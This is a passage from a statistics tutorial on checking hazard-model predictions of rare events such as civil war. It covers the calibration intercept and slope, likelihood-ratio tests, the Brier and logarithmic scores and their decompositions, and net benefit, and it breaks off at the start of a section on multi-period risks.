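Suppose a model's predicted odds of war, ĥ/(1 − ĥ), are wrong in a regular way. They may all be too high by the same factor, and the contrast between safe and dangerous countries may be too strong or too weak. Multiplying the odds by a constant changes their level, and raising them to a power changes the contrast. The corrected odds are then

h/(1 − h) = e^a · (ĥ/(1 − ĥ))^b,

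and taking logarithms gives

logit(h) = a + b·logit(ĥ).

The statistician David Cox proposed this model in 1958. It is an ordinary logistic regression of the outcome on the predicted logit alone. If the predictions need no correction of this kind, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1.

Write L for a row's predicted logit and h̃ for its hazard after the correction. The maximum likelihood estimates of a and b solve the same two equations that a logistic model satisfies on its own data:

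Σ(y − h̃) = 0 and ΣL(y − h̃) = 0.

The left equation makes the predicted and observed totals equal, and the right equation removes any tendency for the errors to rise or fall with the predicted logit L.

For hazards, Berger and Schmid fit the regression to the at-risk rows of the validation data. Their model keeps patients in the risk set after a competing event and weights these later rows by the estimated probability that the patient would still have been under observation. A discrete-time model has an advantage here over the Cox proportional hazards model, which leaves the baseline hazard unspecified. According to the CalibrationCurves documentation on CRAN, one can therefore calculate a calibration slope for a Cox model but not an intercept.

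### Two intercepts with the same name

Analysts estimate a in two ways. The calibration intercept is the estimate of a with b fixed at 1. To fix b, analysts enter the predicted logit as an "offset", a term with no coefficient to estimate. The joint intercept is the estimate of a when the regression estimates a and b together. The two intercepts are very different in the running example.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
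| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration intercept (b fixed at 1) | −0.23 | −0.49 to 0.04 |
| Joint intercept | −1.31 | −1.96 to −0.66 |
| Calibration slope | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.82 |

The calibration intercept is the constant that, when added to every predicted logit, lowers the expected number of wars from 73.8 to the 60 that occurred. Here it is −0.23, which multiplies every predicted odds by e^(−0.23), or about 0.80. Its standard error is 1/√Σh̃(1 − h̃), or 0.13, and depends almost entirely on the number of events, as does the standard error of a single group's rate. The interval includes 0, so the overall excess of predicted wars could be due to chance.

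The calibration intercept can also be small even when the predictions have large errors in opposite directions. The shift of −0.23 corrects the total, but it leaves 34 expected wars in the top group, where 22 occurred. It also worsens the predictions for the eight safest groups, lowering their expected number of wars from 18.6 to 14.9, when 26 occurred.

The joint intercept of −1.31 is the correction at a predicted logit of 0, which is a predicted hazard of 50%. No country-year in the data has a prediction anywhere near that. If −1.31 were a calibration intercept, it would mean that the predicted odds were 3.7 times too high, but the model predicted only 1.23 times as many wars as occurred. The correction at any other logit L is a + (b − 1)L, here −1.31 − 0.36L, which gives the following results.

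| Predicted hazard | Hazard after the joint correction |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.32% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 14% | 7.7% |
| 50% (outside the data) | 21% |

The correction raises predictions below 2.5% and lowers those above it. The joint intercept of −1.31 is the line's value at a predicted logit of 0, which corresponds to a prediction of 50%, far above the highest prediction. With rare events, almost any slope below 1 comes with a clearly negative joint intercept, even if the predicted total number of events is exactly right. The estimates of the intercept and slope are also strongly correlated (0.92 in this example). To make the joint intercept easier to interpret, an analyst can measure the logits from the logit of 2% instead of from 0. The slope stays at 0.64 and the intercept becomes 0.08, so a prediction of 2% should have been about 2.2%.

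The literature confusingly uses "calibration-in-the-large" for two different intercepts. Van Calster and colleagues use it for the intercept estimated with the slope fixed at 1, and say that only this intercept can be interpreted. Berger and Schmid, Ebrahim and El-Kotory, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) use it for the intercept estimated jointly with the slope. A reader who finds an intercept of −1.31 in a paper on rare events therefore needs to know which regression produced it.

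Some papers also misinterpret the sign of the calibration intercept. When b is 1, logit(h) = a + logit(ĥ), so a positive intercept means that the model underestimates the true hazards. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* takes a positive intercept to mean over-confidence. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020), a guide for clinicians, and *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* both take it to mean overestimated risk. Comparing the expected and observed totals shows whether a model's predictions are too high or too low overall.

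### What the slope measures

The slope, b, is the power to which a predicted odds ratio must be raised to get the actual one. If a model predicts that one country's odds of war are eight times another's, and the recalibration model holds, the actual ratio is 8^b.

| Slope | Actual odds ratio | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.35 | The ranking is the wrong way round |
| 0 | 1 | The predictions carry no information about risk |
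| 0.64 | 3.8 | The predictions are too spread out |
| 1 | 8 | The spread is right |
| 1.5 | 23 | The predictions are too bunched |

A negative slope is rare on validation data, and an analyst who finds one should check whether the outcome coding is reversed before interpreting it.

Despite its name, the calibration slope does not fully measure calibration. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, point out that Cox never called it calibration. He described it as a measure of "spread", which shows whether the predictions "vary too much" or "do not vary enough". Adding a constant to every predicted logit leaves the slope unchanged. In the running example, multiplying all the predicted odds by ten would make the model useless, but the slope would still be 0.64. Stevens and Poppe demonstrate this with an equation that predicts the difference between blood pressure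 measured in a clinic and at home. They added 30 mm Hg to every prediction, and the slope stayed at 1.015.

They also examined 33 medical validation papers from 2016 and 2017 and found that 17 used the slope as their only measure of calibration. They would like to drop the name "calibration slope". It is probably too late for that, but their main recommendation, never to report the slope without some measure of the overall level, is easy to follow.

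Stevens and Poppe found that the slope behaves more like a measure of discrimination. In twelve validations of a model for deep-vein thrombosis, the slope had a correlation of 0.95 with the c-statistic (another name for the AUC) and almost none with the ratio of expected to observed events. A simple case helps to explain this. Suppose the predicted logits follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ among rows with the event and μ₀ among rows without it, and with the same variance σ² in both. Bayes' rule then gives exactly the straight line of the recalibration model, with slope

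b = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ².

The numerator is how far apart the model places events and non-events, and the denominator is how much its predictions vary. If a model is used in several new populations where its predictions vary by about the same amount, only the numerator changes much, and both the slope and the AUC rise and fall with it. But doubling all the predicted logits doubles the numerator and quadruples the denominator, so the slope halves while the AUC stays the same.

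### Why overfitting gives a slope below 1

A model overfits when its coefficients reflect chance patterns in the fitting data as well as real ones. Its calibration slope on new data then tends to be below 1.

1. On the fitting data, the slope of a logistic model is 1 by construction, so nothing looks wrong at this stage.
2. Each coefficient is the real effect plus an error due to chance. Take a predictor with no real effect, such as whether a country's name begins with a vowel. Its estimated coefficient will be a little above or below zero. In either case it raises the predictions for some countries and lowers them for others, so it spreads the predictions out.
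3. The highest predictions therefore tend to belong to countries for which both the real risk and the chance error are high. The lowest predictions tend to combine low risk with an error in the other direction.
4. In new data the real effects are still there, but the chance patterns are not. Event rates among the highest predictions are lower than predicted, and those among the lowest are higher. The actual logits vary less than the predicted ones, which means a slope below 1.

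The size of the effect is easy to approximate when events are rare and the model has many predictors. Let V be the variance of the true logits across rows, K the number of coefficients and E the number of events in the fitting data. Chance errors add a variance of roughly K/E to the predicted logits, so that

slope ≈ V/(V + K/E).

With V = 1, 20 coefficients and 60 events, the expected slope is 0.75. With 600 events it is 0.97. The number of rows does not appear in the formula, so a panel with 60 wars can overfit about as badly with 100,000 country-years as with 3,000. The formula also assumes that the analyst chose the predictors in advance. Trying many predictors and keeping the ones that look strong lowers the expected slope further, because K should then include the discarded ones too, at least in part.

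A slope below 1 does not prove overfitting, because changes in the population, chance alone, or other causes can also produce one. An example in the CRAN documentation illustrates the role of chance. The package includes two artificial datasets from the same process. A model with four predictors, fitted to 1,000 rows of one dataset, has a slope of 0.82 on the other, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 0.98. By the reasoning above, fitting four predictors to 1,000 rows should lower the slope by only about 0.01, so most of the shortfall must come from the particular rows in the test data.

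Some papers state the direction backwards. Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Two-Phase Data for Improved Prediction of Survival Outcomes*, write that an overfitted model has a slope above 1 and an underfitted model a slope below 1. In their simulations, one way of filling in missing values of a biomarker led to an average slope of 4.72, which they describe as overfitting. A slope that high means that the predictions were far too close together, as one would expect from too much shrinkage, and their models did use a penalty that shrinks coefficients towards zero. The average is unreliable, because each test set had only about 45 patients, 80% of them censored, and the slopes had a standard deviation of 11.3. The mistake doesn't affect their ranking of the methods, since their own method had the slope closest to 1 (0.94). But it does affect the remedy, because they warn against making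 the imputation more complex, whereas a slope of 4.72 is a reason to shrink less.

### Three likelihood-ratio tests

*Validation of Probabilistic Predictions* (Miller, Langefeld and colleagues, 1993) extended a set of tests for logistic models to probabilities from any source. Berger and Schmid apply three of them to hazards. Each test compares the log-likelihood of the validation data under a restricted and a freer version of the recalibration model. If the restricted version is correct, twice the difference follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter that the freer version estimates.

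For the running example, the log-likelihood is −275.53 for the original predictions (a = 0, b = 1), −274.02 with a free and b fixed at 1, and −267.11 with both free.

| Test | Hypothesis | Statistic | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | a = 0 and b = 1 | 16.8 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Intercept, given slope 1 | a = 0, with b fixed at 1 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Slope, given intercept | b = 1, with a free | 13.8 | 1 | 0.0002 |

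The joint statistic is the sum of the other two, and almost all of the misfit it measures is in the slope. A researcher who tested only the overall level would have found p = 0.08 and might have concluded that the model was well calibrated.

The joint statistic is almost the same as the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic for these data, which fell short of its critical value of 18.3. The joint test's critical value is only 6.0 because it tests for just two kinds of error, a wrong level and a wrong spread. When the errors follow one of these patterns, as they do here, the joint test is much more likely than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test to detect them.

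Like the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, however, it is sensitive to sample size, so the estimates and their intervals matter more than the p-value. The standard version also assumes the rows are independent.

### What the intercept and slope miss

The calibration intercept and slope measure only two kinds of error, so they can miss others. For example, three groups of 1,000 rows each might have predicted logits of −5, −4 and −3.

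| Predicted logit | Predicted hazard | Expected events | Observed events | Observed minus expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | 0.67% | 6.7 | 13 | 6.3 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 18.0 | 6 | −12.0 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 47.4 | 53 | 5.6 |
| Total | | 72.1 | 72 | −0.1 |

These predictions are plainly wrong. The middle group has a third of its expected events and a lower event rate than the group with the lowest predictions, which has about twice as many events as expected. Yet the calibration intercept is −0.002, the slope is 0.98 and the joint test has a p-value of 0.99.

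This follows from the two fitting equations. At a = 0 and b = 1, the errors in the last column add up to −0.1. Multiplied by their logits, they add up to −5 × 6.3 + 4 × 12.0 − 3 × 5.6, or about −0.3. Both sums are close to zero, so the estimates stay close to a = 0 and b = 1. The same happens with any errors in the proportions 1, −2, 1 when the logits are equally spaced. With ten groups there are ten errors but still only two equations, so many patterns of error leave both estimates unchanged.

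Real models can produce patterns like this. The documentation for the calibration package calzone describes a model that is over-confident at low and high probabilities and under-confident in between, yet has a = 0 and b = 1. Van Calster and colleagues' biomarker simulation had a perfect intercept and slope despite a misshapen curve. They also got this result by omitting a strong interaction between two predictors from a model.

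Other checks easily detect the error in the three groups. A three-point version of the decile plot would show it. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which was the weaker test in the running example, is stronger here, with a statistic of 14.8 on three degrees of freedom (p = 0.002). Adding the square of the predicted logit to the recalibration model gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 16.3 on one degree of freedom (p < 0.0001). The GiViTI test, the basis of the calibration belt, generalises this idea. Ebrahim and El-Kotory explain that it replaces the straight line with a polynomial, and that Cox's model is the special case of degree one.

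But a more flexible model needs more events. Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope when the validation dataset is small, because a flexible curve would mostly fit noise. An intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 then rule out errors in the level and spread of the predictions, to the precision their intervals allow, but they don't establish the shape of the calibration curve.

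### Which rows determine the slope

When most hazards are tiny, it is tempting to think that the slope depends only on the few rows with high predictions. The truth is a little more complicated. A group of n rows with predicted logit L contributes

n·h̃(1 − h̃)·(L − L̄)²

to the precision of the slope, where L̄ is the average predicted logit, with each row weighted by h̃(1 − h̃). For rare events, n·h̃(1 − h̃) is close to the number of events one would expect in the group after recalibration. A group therefore has a strong influence if it has many expected events or lies far from the average. In the running example L̄ is −3.34, which corresponds to a hazard of 3.4%.

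| Groups | Observed wars | Share of the slope's precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 | 6 | 39% |
| 5 to 7 | 12 | 17% |
| 8 and 9 | 20 | 2% |
| 10 | 22 | 42% |

Groups 8 and 9 had a third of all the wars but have almost no influence on the slope, because they lie near the point around which the line pivots. The four safest groups are at one end of the line and the top group is at the other, and the six wars in the safest groups have nearly as much influence on the slope as the 22 in the top group. One more war in the bottom group would lower the slope by about 0.03, more than twice as much as one more war in the top group would raise it.

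This makes the slope sensitive to very low predictions. Suppose the model had given the bottom group a hazard of 0.001% instead of 0.1%. The expected number of wars would fall by only 0.3, and the calibration intercept would hardly change. But the one war in that group would be much less likely under the model, and the slope would drop from 0.64 to 0.57. A prediction of exactly 0 has no logit. Some machine-learning methods, such as decision trees with no events in a branch, produce such predictions, and analysts then usually replace the zeros with a small number. If any of those rows has an event, the slope depends on which small number they choose, so they should report that number and recalculate the slope with another.

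The top group matters just as much. Without it, the slope for the remaining 2,700 country-years is 0.72, with an interval from 0.40 to 1.03. The estimate still suggests that the predictions are too spread out, but the evidence is no longer convincing. Refitting the regression without the highest tenth and then without the lowest takes a minute and shows whether a slope describes the whole range of predictions or mainly one end of it.

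### Logit or complementary log-log scale

Cox's model uses logits, but many hazard models use the complementary log-log link. De Cock Campo (2023), in *Towards reliable predictive analytics*, generalises the method to any link function g:

g(h) = a + b·g(ĥ).

If g is the link of the original model, g(ĥ) is the model's weighted sum of predictors, and a slope of 0.64 means that all its effects are too strong by the same proportion. With the complementary log-log link, exponentiating the calibration intercept a gives the factor e^a by which the underlying event rate differs from the predicted one. Berger and Schmid use the logit for recalibration, although they describe the complementary log-log as a popular link for the model itself.

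Calibrated predictions give a = 0 and b = 1 on either scale. The choice of scale matters only for describing miscalibration, and for rare events it makes as little difference as the choice of link in the model. On the complementary log-log scale, the running example has a calibration intercept of −0.23, a joint intercept of −1.30 and a slope of 0.64, practically the same as before.

The logit and complementary log-log scales give different results when hazards are high, as they can be for the end of a war or a spell of unemployment. Suppose a model predicts exit hazards of 5% and 50% for two equally large groups, and the underlying rate of exit in the new data is half the rate implied by the model in both. The true hazards are then 2.5% and 29%. On the complementary log-log scale, this is a shift of −0.69 in each group, with a slope of exactly 1. On the logit scale, the shift is −0.71 in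 one group and −0.88 in the other, so the slope is 0.94. An analyst might mistake this for mild overfitting when only the level is wrong. For hazards this high, recalibrating on the scale of the model's link is better.

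## The Brier score when events are rare

The calibration intercept and slope each describe one kind of error. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in a single measure of how close the predictions came to the outcomes. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts, and medical researchers now use it widely. For N at-risk rows with predicted hazards ĥ and outcomes y, it is the mean squared difference

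BS = (1/N) Σ(ĥ − y)².

A country-year with a predicted hazard of 4.4% adds 0.956² = 0.914 to the sum if war breaks out and 0.044² = 0.002 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Some papers use Brier's original version, which adds the squared errors for both outcomes and so gives values twice as high. The same formula works for cumulative risk over several periods, but censored units then need special treatment.

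### Why the true hazard gives the best expected score

Suppose the true hazard of a row is q and the model predicts p. The outcome is 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q, so the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The prediction p appears only in (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. A score with this property is called strictly proper. A forecaster can't expect to improve it by reporting anything other than the true probability.

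Mean absolute error looks similar to the Brier score, but predicting the true hazard does not minimize its expected value. If the true hazard is 2% and the model predicts p, the expected absolute error is 0.02 + 0.96p, which is lowest at p = 0. Ranking civil war models by mean absolute error would therefore reward a model for predicting that war never happens.

The other term, q(1 − q), comes from the randomness of the outcome, so it remains even when the model is perfect. It is often far larger than the amount a wrong prediction adds to the score. Hoessly (2025) gives an example in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. Predicting 20% when the true risk is 10% raises the expected score by only 0.01. But if the true risk rises from 10% to 20%, and the model predicts it perfectly both times, the expected score rises by 0.07.

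### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts. Take a group of nₖ rows that all have the same predicted hazard pₖ, and let oₖ be their observed event rate. The algebra above also works with oₖ in place of q, so the mean squared error in the group is (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ). Averaging over the groups gives

BS = Σ(nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² + Σ(nₖ/N)oₖ(1 − oₖ).

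If every group had the overall base rate ō, the second sum would be ō(1 − ō). When the group rates differ, it is smaller by exactly their variance. Hence

BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where

- reliability = Σ(nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)²
- resolution = Σ(nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō).

Reliability is the mean squared vertical distance between the points of a decile plot and the diagonal, so lower values are better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' event rates differ from the base rate, and it is higher when the model separates safe countries from dangerous ones. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so the model can't affect it.

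In the running example, the terms are as follows.

| Term | Value | Share from the top group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty | 0.019600 | |
| Reliability | 0.000454 | 98% |
| Resolution | 0.000436 | 65% |
| Brier score | 0.019619 | |

Uncertainty makes up nearly all of the score. The Brier skill score removes it by comparing the model with a constant prediction of the base rate, whose own score is ō(1 − ō):

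skill = 1 − BS/(ō(1 − ō)) = (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty.

The result here is about −0.1%, so by this measure the model is very slightly worse than predicting 2% for every country-year, although it ranks them fairly well, with an AUC of 0.76. The model improves its score by separating the groups, but it loses that gain by predicting 14% in a group where war broke out in 7.3% of the rows.

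Replacing each prediction with its group's observed rate would reduce reliability to zero and raise the skill score to 2.2%. No other adjustment of these ten predictions could do better on these data. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, prove that, in general, recalibration can improve only the reliability term. If a model gives the same prediction to two kinds of country with different hazards, recalibration can't separate them. For the poor democracies and rich autocracies that had true hazards of 1% and 3% but a shared prediction of 2%, the loss is 0.01² = 0.0001, which is small compared with the uncertainty of 0.0196 but nearly a quarter of the running example's resolution.

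A skill score of 2.2% is low, but it may be close to the best possible. If the observed rates were the true hazards of the ten groups, a model that predicted those hazards exactly would have an expected skill score of about 2.2%. A score of 100% would require a predicted probability of 1 for the 60 country-years that had a war and 0 for the other 2,940. By contrast, Kolassa works through 64 predictions of a common event, with 30 successes, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*. Reliability is 0.012, resolution 0.061 and uncertainty 0.249, which gives a skill score of 20%.

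The skill score is also imprecise when events are few. In the running example its 95% interval runs from about −3.8% to 3.6%, even if all rows are independent. One more war in the top group would have raised it from −0.1% to 0.3%. The choice of baseline can change the sign too. The 2% comes from the validation data, so nobody could have known it in advance. If the earlier data had suggested 2.5%, and the analyst had used that as the baseline, the model's skill would have been just above zero. (In a panel that mixes years of peace and war, the usual baseline also inflates skill, because countries mostly stay in the state they are in.)

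Chance also inflates the reliability and resolution terms. Even if the predictions were perfectly calibrated, the observed rates would differ from them by luck. With ten groups of 300 rows and hazards like these, reliability would then average about 0.00006, and dividing the same rows into twenty groups would roughly double that. Resolution is too high by nearly the same amount, for the same reason.

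### What grouping adds

The three terms add up to the score exactly only if all rows in a group have the same prediction, as in the running example. Most models give nearly every row its own prediction. If an analyst sorts such predictions into deciles and uses the group means, the sum needs two more terms, because each group's mean squared error also includes the variance of the predictions within the group, minus twice their covariance with the outcomes.

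Suppose the top group's predictions were 4% for half of its rows and 24% for the other half, with 5 wars in the lower half and 17 in the upper. The mean prediction is still 14% and the observed rate still 7.3%, so the reliability and resolution for ten groups are the same as before. But the predictions within the group now have a variance of 0.0100 and a covariance with the outcomes of 0.0040. This adds 0.0100 − 2 × 0.0040 = 0.0020 to the group's mean squared error and 0.0002 to the overall score, which is nearly half the size of the whole reliability term. Splitting the group in two would reveal the cause, a prediction of 24% where the observed rate was 11.3%.

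### Common misreadings of a low score

Hoessly lists five misconceptions about the Brier score, including that a model is perfect if and only if it scores 0. In a simulation with true risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that predicted every risk exactly still had a median score of 0.167. A score of exactly 0 would require every prediction to be 0% or 100% and to match the outcome, which would be a reason to check the data for mistakes.

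When events are rare, judging a Brier score by how close it is to 0 makes poor models look excellent. The running example scores 0.0196, only slightly lower than the 0.0200 scored by a model that predicts a hazard of zero for every country in every year. That model predicts no wars, although 60 occurred, and cannot distinguish high-risk countries from low-risk ones.

A model with a lower Brier score can be much worse than one with a higher score if the scores come from different datasets. Hoessly simulated risks of osteoporosis and smoking based on a survey in which 7% of people had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. Predictions of osteoporosis risk that were 10 percentage points too high for everyone had a median score of 0.064, while perfect predictions of smoking risk scored 0.168. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) makes the same point about averaging scores over several outcomes.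 Uncertainty is 0.0099 for an outcome with a base rate of 1% and 0.25 for one with a base rate of 50%, so the rarer outcome can have a much lower score even if the model is equally miscalibrated for both.

Even when two populations have the same base rate, the worse predictions can get the better (lower) Brier score. Two of Hoessly's simulations had an average risk of 50%. Predictions with random errors of up to 20 percentage points scored 0.179 when the true risks were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, while predictions equal to the true risks scored 0.200 when those risks were closer to 50%.

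Dividing by the uncertainty doesn't make Brier scores comparable across datasets either, and the journal version of *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* advises against comparing even scaled scores in this way. Suppose two panels both have a base rate of 2%. In the first, half of the rows have a hazard of 1% and half 3%. In the second, a tenth of the rows have a hazard of 11% and the rest 1%. A model that predicted every hazard exactly would have an expected skill of about 0.5% in the first panel and 4.6% in the second, because hazards vary more in the second.

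A low Brier score is not evidence of good calibration, either. In the osteoporosis simulation, adding 10 percentage points to every prediction more than doubled the average predicted risk but raised the median score only from 0.054 to 0.064. The score also doesn't distinguish systematic errors from errors that cancel out. With risks spread evenly from 0 to 1, the median score was 0.176 both when all predictions were 10 percentage points too high and when they were randomly 10 percentage points too high or too low. Comparing predicted and observed totals would distinguish the two cases.

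The remaining two misconceptions instead lead readers to judge a model too harshly. They are that a score near ō(1 − ō) means the model is useless, and that reasonable predictions can't score worse than that. If the true risks lie close together, even a perfect model has little resolution and can barely beat the base rate. In small samples it can even score worse by chance. When Hoessly drew true risks evenly between 0 and 20% for samples of 300, perfect predictions scored worse than the observed base rate 6% of the time.

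### Can squared error separate 0.1% from 1%?

Critics of the Brier score object that it penalizes errors in small probabilities too lightly. Suppose a model predicts a hazard of 0.1% for countries whose true hazard is 1%. It underestimates the hazard tenfold, but its expected score is only (0.009)² = 0.000081 worse than that of a model that predicts 1%.

Many critics of the Brier score prefer the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the observed outcome. It is also strictly proper, and its average over all rows is minus the log-likelihood divided by N. The table compares the two scores when the predicted hazard is 0.1% and the true hazard is 1%, or the reverse. The percentages in brackets show how much each expected score exceeds that of a perfect model.

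| | Truth 1%, prediction 0.1% | Truth 0.1%, prediction 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra Brier score | 0.000081 (0.8%) | 0.000081 (8.1%) |
| Extra logarithmic score | 0.0141 (25%) | 0.0067 (85%) |
| Brier: expected difference ÷ standard error, 1,000 rows | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| Logarithmic: expected difference ÷ standard error, 1,000 rows | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The first two rows support the critics. The error accounts for a much larger share of the logarithmic score than of the Brier score, and the Brier score penalizes the tenfold underestimate and the tenfold overestimate equally.

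Defenders of the Brier score can reply that a small difference is still real, because the score is proper and the better prediction therefore gets a better score on average. Whether a difference can be detected depends on its size relative to the noise. When two models give similar predictions, most of the noise in their scores is the same and cancels out in the comparison. In the last two rows of the table, the logarithmic score is somewhat better at telling the two predictions apart when the model underestimates the hazard, and the Brier score is somewhat better when the model overestimates it.

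A study of earthquake forecasting supports this defence. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, compared a forecast probability of 0.1% per cell with one a third as high, over 10,000 cells of space and time. They calculated a confidence interval for the difference in scores and stated a preference only if it excluded zero. With either score, they preferred the higher forecast when more than 12 cells had an earthquake and the lower one when fewer than 2 did. For counts in between, they could state no preference with either score. If each forecast is the same in every cell, the number of cells with an earthquake contains all the relevant information, so changing the score can't add any.

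The critics have a stronger case when rows with very different hazards are pooled, as they are in nearly every real panel. The running example's model predicts 18.6 wars in the eight safest groups, where 26 occurred. This error accounts for only 2% of the reliability term, because the errors in these groups are fractions of a percentage point and, once squared, are tiny relative to the top group's squared error of 6.7 points. When the logarithmic score is decomposed in the same way, the eight safest groups account for 24% of the reliability term and the top group for 75%. An analyst who wants to know whether a model is right about safe countries will learn almost nothing from a Brier score for the whole panel. Calculating the score separately for low predictions would help.

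### When the two scores disagree

The choice of score changes the verdict on the running example.

| Predictions | Brier score | Brier skill | Logarithmic score | Logarithmic skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% for every row | 0.0200 | −2.0% | infinite | |
| 2% for every row | 0.0196 | 0% | 0.0980 | 0% |
| The model | 0.0196 | −0.1% | 0.0918 | 6.3% |
| Each group's observed rate | 0.0192 | 2.2% | 0.0889 | 9.3% |

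By the Brier score the model is no better than the base rate, while by the logarithmic score it is 6.3% better. The top group shows why. Its observed rate is 7.3%, so the model's 14% is off by 6.7 percentage points and the base rate of 2% by only 5.3. In absolute terms, the base rate is closer. In relative terms, the model is closer, because 14% is about twice the observed rate and 2% is less than a third of it. The logarithmic score also gives the model more credit for recognising the safest countries. (With only 60 wars, this advantage is uncertain as well. The 95% interval for the logarithmic skill runs from about −1% to 14%.)

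The two scores differ most on predictions of zero. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson considers an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and two forecasts, one of zero and one of 1 in 400. The forecast of zero has the better expected Brier score because it is off by 0.001, while the other is off by 0.0015. Jewson calls this plainly wrong, since the first forecast rules out something that does happen and the second is a reasonable attempt at a very small probability. He concludes that forecasters should replace the Brier score with the likelihood. Serafini and colleagues state more generally that, for any true probability below one half, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability.

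This argument appeals to intuition, as Jewson acknowledges, and it doesn't show that the Brier score is improper, since a forecast of exactly 1 in 1,000 would beat both. The example shows that when every available forecast is wrong, the user has to decide which kind of error is worse. For someone who plans evacuations, treating a real danger as impossible is probably worse. The Brier score does not distinguish between overestimating and underestimating a probability by the same amount, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) also observes.

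The logarithmic score has the opposite weakness. If a war occurs in a single row where the predicted hazard was zero, the whole score becomes infinite, however good the other 2,999 predictions are. If the predicted hazard was very small but not zero, the penalty is finite but still large. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) reports that the logarithmic score varied much more than the Brier score for some methods, mainly random forests, which often produced extreme predictions. Both scores still gave largely the same comparison between the study's new method and its competitors.

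Some authors argue for the logarithmic score on principle. Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, derives it as the only measure that is additive, strictly proper and "local", meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the observed outcome. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) also objects that the Brier score depends on events that did not happen, and considers the logarithmic score better suited to rare events because it is more sensitive to small probabilities. For hazards, sensitivity is a better argument than locality. A hazard forecast has only two possible outcomes, so the probability of one determines the probability of the other, and any score can be written in terms of the observed outcome and its forecast probability.

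The choice of score should depend on how the predictions will be used. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers studied forecasts of world events with a family of proper scores and found that their conclusions varied greatly depending on which score they used. For rare transitions it makes sense to report both scores, since a disagreement like the one above shows that the model's errors are large in absolute terms but modest in relative terms, or the reverse.

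### Giving rare events more weight

Another apparent remedy is to count each event more heavily than each non-event. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* finds that Brier scores weighted this way stop depending on the base rate only if the weights are inversely proportional to the shares of events and non-events. At a base rate of 2%, each event would then count 49 times as much as a non-event.

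Such a score is no longer proper. For a country with a true hazard of 2%, a prediction of 50% minimises the expected weighted score. Choosing models this way would favour those that hugely exaggerate the risk of war. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) offers a version that can weight missed events and false alarms differently but remains proper.

The relative harm of misses and false alarms matters because the ordinary Brier score can rank models in an order that makes no sense for the decision at hand. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, point out that the ranking can change with the base rate alone. Suppose one warning system detects 95% of wars but also gives a warning in 20% of peaceful years, while another detects 60% of wars and gives a warning in 2% of peaceful years. If a warning counts as a prediction of 1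 and its absence as 0, the more sensitive system has the better score at a base rate of 50% (0.125 against 0.210) and a far worse one at 2% (0.197 against 0.028). But a government that would accept many false alarms to avoid missing one war might still want the more sensitive system.

### What to report

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, review 32 measures for models that predict a binary outcome. They group the measures into five domains: discrimination, calibration, overall performance, classification and clinical utility. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both measures of overall performance. They describe the Brier score as strictly proper and useful for comparing models on the same dataset, but rate it "not inadvisable, but not essential" because they find separate checks of discrimination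 and calibration more informative. They give the calibration intercept and slope the same rating.

They recommend reporting four things:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot, preferably a smooth one with confidence intervals
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit
- a plot of the predicted probabilities, shown separately for cases with and without the event.

The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps the same four.

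Their case study shows how the measures complement each other. They tested ADNEX, a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women, 49% of whom had a malignant tumour. There were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. Recalibration lowered the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118 and raised the skill score from 47% to 53%, but left the AUC at 0.91. A reader could not have known from the Brier score of 0.133 alone that the predictions were too low or that the model ranked patients well.

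Net benefit measures whether acting on the predictions does more good than harm. Suppose a government takes preventive action whenever the predicted hazard is above a threshold c. Net benefit is the number of correct alarms minus the number of false alarms times c/(1 − c), all divided by the number of rows. Never acting has a net benefit of zero. In the running example, a threshold of 10% selects only the top group, which contains 22 wars and 278 peaceful country-years. The net benefit is (22 − 278/9)/3,000 = −0.003, so using the model is worse than never acting. With a threshold of 5%, the same 300 country-years give (22 − 278/19)/3,000 = 0.002, so using the model is better than never acting. The Brier score is 0.0196 at both thresholds.

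## From one-period hazards to risks over several periods

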